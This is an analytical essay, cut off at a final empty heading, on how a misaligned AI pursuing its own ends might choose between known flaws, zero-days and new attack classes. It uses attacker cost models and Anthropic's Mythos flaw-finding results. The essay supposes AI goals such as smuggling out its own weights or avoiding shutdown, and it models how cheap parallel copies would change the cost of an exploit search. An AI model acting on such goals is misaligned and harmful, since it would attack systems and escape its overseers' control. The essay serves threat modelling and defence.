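# How Cheap Parallel Thinking and Indifference to Profit Change an AI Attacker's Choices

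## What an attacker chooses between

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter a computer system, damage it or take data from it without permission. Defenders have learned nearly everything they know about such attacks from human attackers, who need skilled labour that is scarce and expensive. Most criminals also need to make money from their attacks, and they risk losing their careers and freedom. An AI system attacking for its own goals might escape some of these limits. It could run many copies at once, work for as long as it stayed switched on, search software that no human would think worth examining, and break in without having to sell anything afterwards.

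Such an attacker might invent new attacks, but the same traits also reduce the resources it needs to repeat old ones, which gives it less reason to look for new ones. Which effect is stronger depends on what counts as new and on the resources the alternatives require.

### An attacker with ends of its own

A misaligned AI here means an AI system that pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. Published definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), uses a stricter definition, in which the system must knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent. However, it uses "knowingly" loosely enough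 to include even an instinctive bias the model learned in training. Neither definition requires malice or consciousness.

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, where the AI is the adversary, from misuse, where the adversary is a user who instructs the system to do harm. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes a case of misuse. The company's threat analysts found an attacker with a working method for exploiting an undisclosed software flaw, and they believe someone used AI to develop the method, which made this the first such case they had identified. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. However much of the work the AI did, the plan was the attacker's, and the attacker would be the one to gain from it or go to prison for it.

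Hijacking an AI agent also counts as misuse, because the agent then serves the hijacker's ends. The AI security firm Irregular distinguishes the risk that attackers can redirect a company's agent with planted instructions from the risk that the agent can itself be misaligned and become the threat actor. Shah and colleagues give an example of a mixed case, in which a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model).

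A criminal who rents an AI model also gets cheap labour that works in parallel and does not tire, so a misaligned AI differs only in being indifferent to profit and having no career. The considerable evidence that AI makes hacking cheaper therefore does not show that a misaligned AI would choose different attacks from a criminal with the same model. There is much less evidence about misaligned attackers themselves, but Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, treats the recent incidents in which AI agents hacked third parties as real-world evidence on misalignment.

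### Known flaws, new flaws and new classes

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Here the term also includes the people around the system, since an attacker can deceive them. An exploit is a working method of turning a flaw into access or damage. Either the flaw or the exploit can be new while the other is old.

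The least novel option is an N-day, a flaw that is already public but still works on machines without the fix. In December 2020, Tielei Wang and Xinru Chi found a flaw in the core of Apple's operating systems. They noticed that Apple had already fixed it in test versions of its newer releases, and they presented it at a conference in April 2021. Defenders caught an exploit in real use that attacked only the older macOS 10 and used the same technique Wang and Chi had presented. An attacker who uses an N-day needs machines without the fix but doesn't have to discover a flaw. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's attacks, reports that the time between the publication of such flaws and their widespread use by several groups is shrinking.

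A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's makers. The word sounds like the top of the scale, and people often use it that way. Yet NIST's entry *zero day attack* asks only that the flaw be previously unknown, and Charrier and colleagues count any flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Both definitions concern who knew what, and when. Neither concerns the kind of flaw. (The border with known flaws is also less sharp than it looks. Attackers in 2022 could use N-days "that functioned as 0-days", as Google (2023) put it, and the macOS exploit appears in a published count of zero-days.)

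The MOVEit attack of 2023 shows that a zero-day can be a new instance of a well-known kind of flaw. CL0P, a Russian ransomware group, exploited an undisclosed flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program that organisations use to send files. Reed (2023) thought it might be the most devastating use of a zero-day ever, and by that July counted at least 122 affected organisations and roughly 15 million people whose data the group had exposed. The flaw was an SQL injection, in which a program passes a stranger's text to its database and the database runs part of it as a command. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, noted in a joint alert with the FBI that this kind of flaw had been widely documented for two decades and that effective mitigations existed.

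Most zero-days that defenders catch look like this. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022), from Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, covers the 58 that came to light that year. Of these, 39 were memory corruption bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, and most of the 39 belonged to a few well-known types. Only two of the 58 stood out to Stone as novel, and both were parts of one attack on iPhones. One began from a classic integer overflow (a number too large for the space set aside for it), and she was impressed by the ingenuity of the exploit rather than the bug. The other escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off area for untrusted code, using only logic errors and no memory corruption. That is unusual, but probably neither is a new kind of attack.

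Later counts show a similar pattern. Midway through 2022, Stone (2022) found that at least half of the year's zero-days so far were closely related to earlier bugs, many because the maker had blocked one route to a flaw without fixing its root cause. Over the full year, Google classed 17 of 41 zero-days as variants of previously reported flaws. For 2025, Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days. About 35% were memory-safety errors, and SQL injection was still common in web-facing business equipment.

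These figures cover only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed, and Stone acknowledges that nobody knows what share goes undetected. If defenders are worse at noticing new methods, which seems likely, the counts understate how common those methods are. The counts do show that attackers get good results without new methods.

A new attack class is a way of breaking systems that doesn't fit any category defenders already recognise. Spectre is the clearest modern example. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back to where it was. Engineers had assumed that these mistakes were harmless, because the discarded work was supposed to leave nothing behind. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that it leaves traces in the cache, the small fast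 memory beside the processor. An attacker can work out another program's secrets by timing later memory reads.

The weakness was present in Intel, AMD and ARM processors in billions of devices. It undermined the assumptions behind several standard defences, including the separation that an operating system keeps between programs. Makeshift countermeasures were possible in some cases, but Kocher and colleagues concluded that a sound solution needed changes to processor designs. A new class appeals to an attacker mainly because defenders have no ready answer while he alone knows the method.

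Kocher and colleagues describe Spectre as a combination of methods from three older lines of attack, so "new class" cannot mean that every ingredient is new. A more practical test is whether the flaw fits the existing catalogues. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a standard list of weakness types, eventually added four entries for flaws like Spectre, as Dark Reading reported in *MITRE Rolls Out 4 Brand-New CWEs for Microprocessor Security Bugs*. The SQL injection in MOVEit needed no new entry. This test works only in hindsight, and a committee's decisions about what to add are a rough guide to novelty, but it separates the clear cases.

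Novelty in this sense is also temporary. By the time of *Penetrating Shields* (2023), a survey of defences against memory corruption, researchers had demonstrated many variants of Spectre and the related Meltdown, so another variant found today is a new flaw of a known class.

### The value of a campaign

Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that, for a criminal motivated by money, an attack's expected gain, averaged over successes and failures, must exceed its cost. That cost includes finding suitable victims and monetization, the work of turning access into money. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a similar toy model in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, where the value of an attack is the profit per exploit times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit.

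Both deal with attackers who want money. The following formula, a simplification made for this reference, keeps their structure and makes room for other motives, repeated attempts and the risk of getting caught:

V = P·B − F − n·c − D·L

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | net value of the campaign to the attacker |
| P | chance that the campaign succeeds |
| B | value of success |
| F | fixed cost: what it takes to develop the method before anyone uses it once |
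| n | number of attempts |
| c | cost of each attempt |
| D | chance of detection |
| L | loss to the attacker if detected |

Suppose, in invented units, that a campaign exploiting a familiar kind of flaw has a 0.3 chance of success, and success is worth 100. The method costs 5 to develop, each of the 50 attempts costs 0.2, and the attacker has a 0.2 chance of being detected and losing 40. Then V = 30 − 5 − 10 − 8 = 7, so the campaign is just worth running.

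The formula leaves out a good deal. More attempts usually raise both P and D, so the terms are not independent. It also has no term for time, so success next week counts the same as success in three years. The formula describes which options are worthwhile, and an attacker that reliably pursues a goal will tend to choose those options whether or not it does this calculation.

B need not be money. Carlini and colleagues set other motives aside in their analysis, but they list several that have driven human attackers: curiosity, ideology, disruption, trade secrets, and national security. For a misaligned AI, B might be a copy of its weights outside the developer's control, or the means to avoid a shutdown. But B must be measured in the same unit as the costs, and nobody knows how many hours of computing power an escape is worth to such a system.

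Each supposed advantage of the AI attacker affects a different part of the calculation. Many copies searching widely would lower F and c, because a run, meaning one attempt by one copy of a model at a task, uses computing time instead of paid human labor. Carlini and colleagues expect this to expose neglected software to attack, because AI models could find thousands of easy bugs in products with only thousands of users. That would greatly change who gets attacked without involving any new class of attack.

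Patience has no symbol of its own, but an attacker that can wait for B can take on longer projects, with a large F or a large n spread over months. Patience may also lower D, if slow attempts attract less notice.

Indifference to profit changes B, because the attacker can value things that no criminal could sell. It also removes monetization from the attacker's costs. Herley observes that many non-financial attackers have succeeded once they have access, whereas a thief still has the hard part to do. L is lower because software has no career to lose and no reason to fear prison or disgrace. It is not zero, because detection could still lead to a shutdown or to a patch that makes the method worthless.

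None of this by itself favours new kinds of attack, because an attacker compares V across its options, and a change affects the choice only if it helps one option more than another. Suppose that a new attack class would raise the chance of success in the example to 0.8, cut the chance of detection to 0.05 and need only 5 attempts, but would cost 200 to develop. At human prices its V is −123, against 7 for the familiar flaw, so nobody would try it. If AI divides F and c by ten, V rises to about 58 for the new class and about 20 for the familiar flaw, and the new class becomes the better choice. But if the new class had cost 1,000 to develop at human prices, the same discount would leave its V at about −22, and the familiar flaw would remain the better choice. Whether the AI's advantages favour new kinds of attack therefore needs to be tested, and depends on how far they lower the cost of discovery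 and how much the old methods still earn.

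## Why profit-seeking humans keep to known methods

Criminals who attack computers for money use very few of the tens of thousands of publicly known flaws. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite a count of about 100 flaws that attackers on the web exploited, out of 50,000 in public databases. That count doesn't fit at all with the usual assumption in security models that an attacker will eventually use any available flaw. The cost of reaching victims and building exploits explains the count better.

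### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet, many without even basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to be harmed each year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain this by looking at how the cost of an attack grows with the number of people attacked. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N users, Herley calls an attack scalable when C(2N) is much smaller than 2·C(N). For example, a criminal who has written a fake bank email can send it to two million people for little more than it costs to send it to one million. In a targeted attack, the attacker has to research, telephone or otherwise work on each victim, so C(N) grows in proportion to N.

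Scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people than targeted ones, so a targeted attacker can compete only if her victims are worth far more than the average user. She must be able to tell who is valuable before she starts work, or she will choose at random and get average victims. Value must also be concentrated in a few people, or even the best victim won't be worth much more than the rest. Wealth is concentrated enough, since by Herley's figure fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth. A sensible targeted attacker therefore leaves the other 98% alone, because time spent on them lowers her average.

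Nor is a rich victim necessarily a good one. The victim has to fall for the attack, and the attacker has to get the money out in a way that the bank can't reverse. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls such victims viable and works out how common they need to be. If a fraction d of users is viable, each viable user yields a net gain of G, and each failed attack costs C, then attacking everyone pays only when

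d > C / (G + C)

When d, the share of users who are viable, is 1%, the gain from a success has to exceed 99 times the cost of an attack. Otherwise the attacker has to pick out the viable users in advance, which is hard. If one user in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, he needs a sign that is about 500 times as common among viable users as among the others. Herley notes that a mammogram, after decades of research, flags women with cancer only about 14.5 times as often as women without it. Nigerian scammers solve this problem by sending an email so far-fetched that only the most gullible reply, which saves them from spending hours on people who would never pay.

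Florêncio and Herley conclude in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that a determined attacker who targets one user needs to beat only that user's weakest defence, but an attacker who targets millions of people has to make a profit across all of them. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Many attacks, ingenious new ones as well as crude ones, are technically possible and would even be profitable against particular people, but lose money when used on millions.

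Breaking in was also often easier than getting money out. Bank transfers are mostly reversible, so a thief with stolen passwords needed "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on irreversibly. Each mule could be used for only one or two transfers. Herley reports that criminals could sell access to infected computers for about $100 to $180 per thousand machines in developed countries, and that a network of infected machines that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. With earnings this low, a cleverer way of infecting computers wouldn't have added much to anyone's income.

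This part of the argument is out of date. Herley mentions ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, as one more possible strategy against people without good backups, but it has since become the main business. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* finds ransomware in 48% of breaches, with a median payment of $139,875, although 69% of victims didn't pay. Extortion has made access to companies much easier to turn into money, but this is true whether the criminal got in with a new exploit or an old password.

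Cheaper labour would make additional targeted attacks profitable too, but these would mostly be familiar ones, such as well-researched fraudulent emails.

### The work-averse attacker

Herley's models are about victims, while Allodi, Massacci and Williams ask when an attacker who already has a working exploit will develop another. They consider only mass attackers, who use shared tools against large numbers of low-value targets, and not the specialised groups that pursue a few valuable ones. By "work-averse" they mean only that an attacker weighs effort against income, and so won't build a new exploit while the old one still brings in enough.

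In their model, developing an exploit has a large fixed cost. The exploit then works on every machine with the flaw, and that number shrinks as owners install the fix. If N machines exist and a fraction θ of them has the flaw, N·θ·e^(−λt) are still open after time t, where λ is the rate at which the fix spreads. Keeping the exploit in use costs almost nothing, because attackers can automatically disguise its code from antivirus programs in minutes. Income therefore falls slowly while costs stay near zero, and the attacker is under no pressure to do anything. A second exploit would mean paying the fixed cost again, and would add only machines that the first couldn't reach. With F for the fixed cost, as before, the best moment to introduce the new exploit is

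T* = (1/δ) · ln[ F/r − M · δ/(λ + δ) ]

Here r is the revenue per machine, M is the number of machines the new exploit adds, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The formula applies when the bracket is at least 1. A higher fixed cost lengthens the wait, and higher revenue per machine or more new machines shorten it.

Allodi and colleagues derive three main predictions:

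1. Mass attackers will use only one exploit per version of a program, because a second flaw in the same version opens the same machines.
2. They will mostly choose flaws that are easy to exploit reliably, because these cost less to develop.
3. They will be slow to take up new flaws.

To test this, the researchers used records extracted in July 2013 from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years each. Symantec's software recognises an attack by its signature, a characteristic pattern, and the researchers matched each signature to the public flaw it exploits. They then paired earlier attacks with later ones and recorded the delay between them. The statistical analysis has 2,324,500 observations. There were only 1,573 distinct signatures, and the researchers dropped 112 of those because each could refer to more than one flaw.

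If attackers are work-averse, most pairs of attacks should target the same flaw twice. Pairs that target different flaws in different versions of the same program should be rarer, and pairs that target different flaws in the same version should be rarest. Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common type in all four groups of software: servers, browser plug-ins, office programs and Internet Explorer. The full predicted order held for plug-ins. Office programs had no attacks on a new flaw, and for servers the two rarer types were too close in frequency to separate.

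Internet Explorer was an exception to the pattern, with more second exploits for the same version than for different versions. Allodi and colleagues traced this to a single pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, published 98 days apart. The published exploit code for one was essentially the code for the other, rearranged and with different variable names. Without that pair, the predicted order returned. An explanation found after seeing the data deserves some suspicion, but this one follows directly from the model, because attackers made the second exploit when it took almost no work.

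Attackers were slow to change exploits, as predicted. A second attack became more likely to target a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. An earlier study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that attackers use an exploit for about two years before replacing it, and that new exploits arrive at a pace set by software updates rather than by how long the flaw has been public. Both studies used Symantec's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

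The evidence that attackers prefer easy flaws is less direct. The researchers couldn't observe what exploits cost, so they used a standard rating of how complex each flaw is to exploit, and reasoned that an easy exploit needs fewer victims to pay for itself. In their fullest models, which control for the type of user, an easy second flaw was associated with roughly 27% to 37% fewer attacked machines, the direction they predicted. However, the ordinary regression explains only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked, and with over two million observations nearly any effect is statistically significant.

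Allodi and colleagues also consider other explanations. One is that only a handful of people can write good exploits, and that these people are too busy to write more, rather than unwilling. The researchers doubt this because underground markets have many competing sellers. Another is that criminals struggle to find suppliers for the different parts of an attack. The data can't show which explanation is correct. Records of this kind also probably undercount new exploits, because a signature exists only for an attack that somebody has already recognised.

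Still, the model is useful for thinking about an attacker with different costs. In the model, an attacker exploits every flaw when developing an exploit costs almost nothing compared with what it earns. Criminals neglect most known flaws because exploits are expensive to build. If AI made exploits cheap, the model would predict many more of them for flaws that are already public, well before anyone needed a new class of attack.

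### How breaches begin now

The Symantec records stop in 2013, and criminals have since changed how they get in. Verizon sorted the known ways attackers got in for about 20,000 breaches, mostly from the year ending in autumn 2025, excluding mistakes and misuse of legitimate access. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives similar figures for the 2025 investigations in which Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, could identify how the attackers got in.

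| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 17% (11% by voice, 6% by email) |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Pretexting | 6% | – |
| Foothold from another group | – | 10% |

Credentials are passwords and other proofs of identity, and pretexting means winning a victim's trust with an invented story. Mandiant's and Verizon's categories don't match exactly. Mandiant's clients also attract more spies. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) classes only 41% of the groups Mandiant observed as financially motivated, while money is the motive in 98% of the finance breaches and 99% of the healthcare breaches in Verizon's data.

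Exploited flaws had already led Mandiant's list for five years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that in Verizon's list they rose from 20% a year earlier and took first place for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to slow patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, so it doesn't necessarily mean attackers are turning to new methods. In 2025 organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The table counts only the first step of each breach, so it understates the role of passwords. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* notes that attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches.

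The headline figures don't separate N-days from zero-days, but the three flaws Mandiant's investigators met most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days. Mandiant links the Oracle attacks to suspected members of a criminal group called FIN11, and the extortion emails carried the name of CL0P, the brand behind the MOVEit attack. So some profit-seekers do pay for new flaws, presumably when one flaw gives access to many rich organisations at once and the fixed cost is small compared with the total takings. The flaws were still of familiar kinds. SAP's program failed to check whether a user had permission to upload files, and Oracle's failed to check properly who the user was.

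New flaws also become known quickly. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before SAP released a fix in April 2025, and six more used it afterwards. That is much faster than the two-year cycle in the Symantec data, which suggests that the cycle fits older attacks on ordinary PCs better than today's attacks on companies. The six later groups were still avoiding work, because somebody else had already found the flaw.

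Criminals who already have AI have mostly used it for known methods. Verizon found that the typical attacker sought AI help with 15 different techniques, and that AI-assisted malware usually used techniques with dozens of existing examples (the median was 55). Under 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one previous example or none. These figures largely predate the models of 2026, which are much better at finding flaws.

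### Whether attackers lack new flaws

Those newer models prompted many predictions of a surge in attacks. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tests AI models for hacking ability and has since co-founded a security company, disputes the reasoning behind these predictions. His *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* (2026), a response to alarm about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, argues that people attack computers to get something they want, by the easiest means their circumstances allow. In Saxe's view, most groups of attackers can already get most of what they want through simple phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws. A lack of new flaws doesn't hold them back, so a machine that finds more will not by itself produce many more attacks.

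Saxe argues that greater capability doesn't automatically lead to more attacks, citing chatbots, synthetic voices and deepfakes. These tools cost almost nothing and take no special skill, but he says attackers have adopted them gradually and with far less effect on fraud and misinformation than alarming forecasts suggested. He expects attackers to adopt new exploits even more slowly, because using one against a real target takes much more skill and infrastructure than adding AI to a phishing business.

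One reader objected that the flood has arrived, citing the FBI's annual reports on internet crime, in which reported fraud losses grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. The reader put the growth at 20–30% a year, but the two totals imply about 38%. Saxe told ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, that cybercrime had grown about 10% a year over the past decade, but admitted that the data are murky.

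A fivefold rise in five years makes it hard to argue that little has changed, but it doesn't show that AI caused the rise. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and if losses grew as steadily from 2020 as the reader says, a good part of the growth came before criminals had such tools. Saxe says that the FBI has attributed only small additional losses to AI so far. The objection also weakens his analogy more than his main claim. Fraud relies on deceiving people and doesn't require a new software flaw, so if criminals can multiply their takings through deception, they have even less reason to look for flaws.

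The evidence is weaker for Saxe's claim, in the same interview, that at least a plurality of break-ins start with social engineering (deceiving people) rather than with exploits. In both Verizon's and Mandiant's latest figures, exploits account for more break-ins than phishing and pretexting combined. If stolen credentials, which attackers often get by deception, are added to phishing and pretexting, the total is 35% against 31% for exploits in Verizon's figures, but 26% against 32% in Mandiant's. Old flaws and old tricks may well be enough for most criminals, but exploits account for too large a share of break-ins to ignore.

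He told ChinaTalk that criminal gangs are businesses, and that there is no reason to expect a ransomware gang in Belarus to adopt AI faster than a consulting firm does. Slow adoption may therefore explain why the damage has been limited, in which case more damage is coming. He suggests that policymakers prepare for three possibilities of roughly equal weight: little changes, matters get gradually worse, or attackers acquire large numbers of AI agents that greatly enlarge their business.

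All of this concerns existing human groups, whose habits, suppliers and need for income partly explain why phishing and known flaws are enough for them. Saxe's own test is to ask which attackers new capabilities would unblock and what goals they could then pursue for the first time. A misaligned AI could use its capabilities without waiting for a gang to change its habits, and it might want access to a well-defended system that old flaws and stolen passwords don't open. A shortage of new flaws could then be an obstacle, and the behaviour of criminals gives little indication of how hard the AI would work to overcome it.

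## What many copies searching in parallel can find, and at what cost

An AI that needs a new flaw has to search for one, and whether it does depends on the cost. When humans did the searching, it mostly required the time of a few experts. The best public evidence of what a search costs an AI comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In April 2026, its security team published results from about a month of work with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. People chose the targets and wanted the flaws fixed, so the results can show what a search finds and costs, but not what a misaligned AI would look for.

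### How Anthropic divided the work

For *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave a copy of the model a short instruction, essentially to find a security flaw. The copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported a flaw with a demonstration or answered that there was none.

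If a thousand copies start from the same place, many of them will find the same flaw. The testers therefore had the model first rate every file in the project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that handles raw data from the internet might get a 5. They then assigned each copy a different file, highest-rated first. At the end, another copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and worth attention, which removed problems that would affect one user in a million. Human experts checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

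In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the search found a 27-year-old memory error that lets a stranger crash a machine over the network. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old error cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anyone attempting a similar search on another system would need to budget for the thousand runs.

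Several hundred runs of an AI model, at a cost of roughly $10,000, found a 16-year-old memory error and several other important flaws in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tests had hit the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The testers don't consider the memory error critical, and they think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

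The third and most serious find was a 17-year-old memory overflow in FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos Preview found it and wrote an exploit that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of an affected server. This took several hours and a scan of hundreds of files, with no human help after the first request. The flaw is fairly simple. Carlini and colleagues think flaws like it survive because people assume somebody has already checked such an important file, whereas a searcher with enough copies can check every important file.

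### What outsiders found when they checked

The numbers grew quickly after April. Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 suspected flaws in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and high or critical. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 security fixes in one release of Firefox, compared with 22 from an earlier collaboration that used Claude Opus 4.6.

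Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a file-transfer tool with billions of installations, was less impressed. Someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl for him and reported five "confirmed" flaws. As Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl up 2026 summary*, his team spent hours on them and found one low-severity flaw, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. Earlier AI tools had already led to two or three hundred bug fixes in curl, so the easy-to-find bugs were gone. Even so, he saw no sign that the new model was much better than its predecessors.

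In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought the data looked suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without giving details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) later examined Anthropic's public ledger, almost five months into the project. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 had been fixed. Anthropic had withdrawn 245, more than maintainers had fixed, which made Garrity question the company's claim that about 91% of its findings are real.

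The withdrawn findings make up 9% of the ledger, roughly what a 91% success rate would produce, so that comparison is less damaging than it looks. But most of the other entries have no fix yet, so the rate could still turn out lower. Garrity's severity figures are more troubling. Among findings that both sides had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. An attacker can't do much with a real flaw that turns out to be minor, so this severity gap reduces the value of the long list more than the false alarms do.

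Other checks tested whether the search needs such an expensive model. Anthropic charged the programme's participants $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding flaws, reports that all eight other models it tested detected the FreeBSD flaw when given the relevant code. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) argues that choosing the code in advance skips the search. When Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file, none correctly identified either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw.

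AISLE replied with *System Over Model*, in which a small model scanned an entire codebase rather than hand-picked snippets and still detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests. Whether this makes the search cheaper depends on how many false alarms someone has to check for each real flaw. By October 2026, Anthropic was also offering approved security professionals Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview. The April prices are probably better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

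### The arithmetic of repeated runs

If each run has the same chance p of finding a usable flaw, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance (p) of finding the flaw and costs $20, about the average in the OpenBSD search. A thousand runs give a 63% chance of success for $20,000, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs and $60,000. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/p runs, so for a flaw that is ten times harder to find, it would cost about $600,000.

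Running many copies shortens the wait but doesn't reduce this cost. If a run takes three hours (an invented figure), one copy needs 9,000 hours, or a little over a year, while a thousand copies working in parallel need nine hours.

The value of p is only an illustration, but one of Anthropic's tests produced a similar figure. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The model took full control of ten targets, or one per 700 runs. With only one run at each entry point, we can't tell whether every target had a 1-in-700 chance of being taken over on each run, or ten were easy for this model and the rest were beyond its ability. With more runs, the model would eventually take over nearly all the targets in the first case but achieve almost nothing in the second.

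The formula assumes the first situation. To allow for the second, let b be the chance that the model can't see the flaw at all, however often it looks. The chance of success becomes

(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

and with b at 40% no number of copies can get past 60%.

| Runs | Cost | Chance if runs are independent | Chance with a 40% risk of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 63% | 38% |
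| 3,000 | $60,000 | 95% | 57% |
| 6,000 | $120,000 | 99.8% | 59.9% |

The second $60,000 raises the chance of success by less than three percentage points. After 3,000 failed runs, the chance that the model cannot find the flaw has risen from 40% to about 93%, and another 1,000 runs have only about a 4% chance of success. A sensible attacker would stop well before that and try another target, method or model.

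### Blind spots that copies share

Copies of one model have the same training and largely the same habits, so they probably share blind spots. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) measured this fairly directly by having AI agents try to reproduce 100 publicly known flaws in the kernel (the core) of Linux. One run succeeded on 56 flaws and an identical second run on 52. If the two runs' successes had been independent, together they should have covered about 79 flaws, but they covered 63. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added one more, and further attempts added none.

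A handful of repeats can't show that the other 36 flaws were impossible for the model to find, because a flaw with a 1-in-1,000 chance per run would look the same. The repeats do show that the average success rate is a poor guide to what repetition will achieve. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for Mythos Preview, which had 50 attempts at triggering each of 18 known Firefox flaws. It succeeded all 50 times on seven of them, so 49 of the 50 attempts on each of those seven were redundant.

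Searches that don't start from a known flaw also have falling returns:

- In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), an average run recovered about 68% to 91% of the confirmed flaws that a model found in two runs.
- *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical runs on an image-handling library, which flagged 243 suspicious places in all. Any three runs covered about 76% of them on average, and any five about 86%.
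- *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI reports with those of a conventional scanner over five repeated scans. Of the scanner's findings that the models also found, 85% turned up in every scan, but only 14% of the models' additional reports did.

The Snyk result suggests that much of the variety between copies is noise. But some of the additional reports may be real flaws that the scanner missed, and Snyk has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the scanner.

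When a search turns up fewer new bugs, the program may be running out of them, or the model may be unable to find the ones that remain. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) reports an example of the second case. Across 12 parts of the Windows kernel, the model Grok found 18 distinct bugs with the first share of its budget, 6 with an equal second share and 1 with the third. Another model, Sol, found 116 bugs in the same 12 parts on the same budget, so many bugs remained when Grok had almost stopped finding new ones.

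A different model therefore helps more than another thousand copies of the same one. If two models each had an independent 40% chance of missing a flaw, using both would raise the maximum share of flaws found from 60% to 84%. The real gain would be smaller, because models' errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Its main evidence is multiple-choice questions, so the finding may not carry over exactly to code. A criminal can rent models from several companies. A misaligned AI might be able to do that too, but if it can only run copies of itself, those copies will share its blind spots.

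Some of these blind spots depend on the instructions rather than the model. In Semgrep's test, Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts when given the whole file, but identified at least two of the flaw's three components every time when given only the relevant function. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw in all eight attempts even when given only the function. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes another group's test, in which Opus 4.6 reproduced the same flaw three times out of three and GPT-5.4 failed every time. A searcher can get past some blind spots by dividing the code differently or changing the question, which costs very little. So b depends on the search as well as the model, and the 60% ceiling applies to an attacker that keeps repeating the same search.

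### What an automatic check is worth

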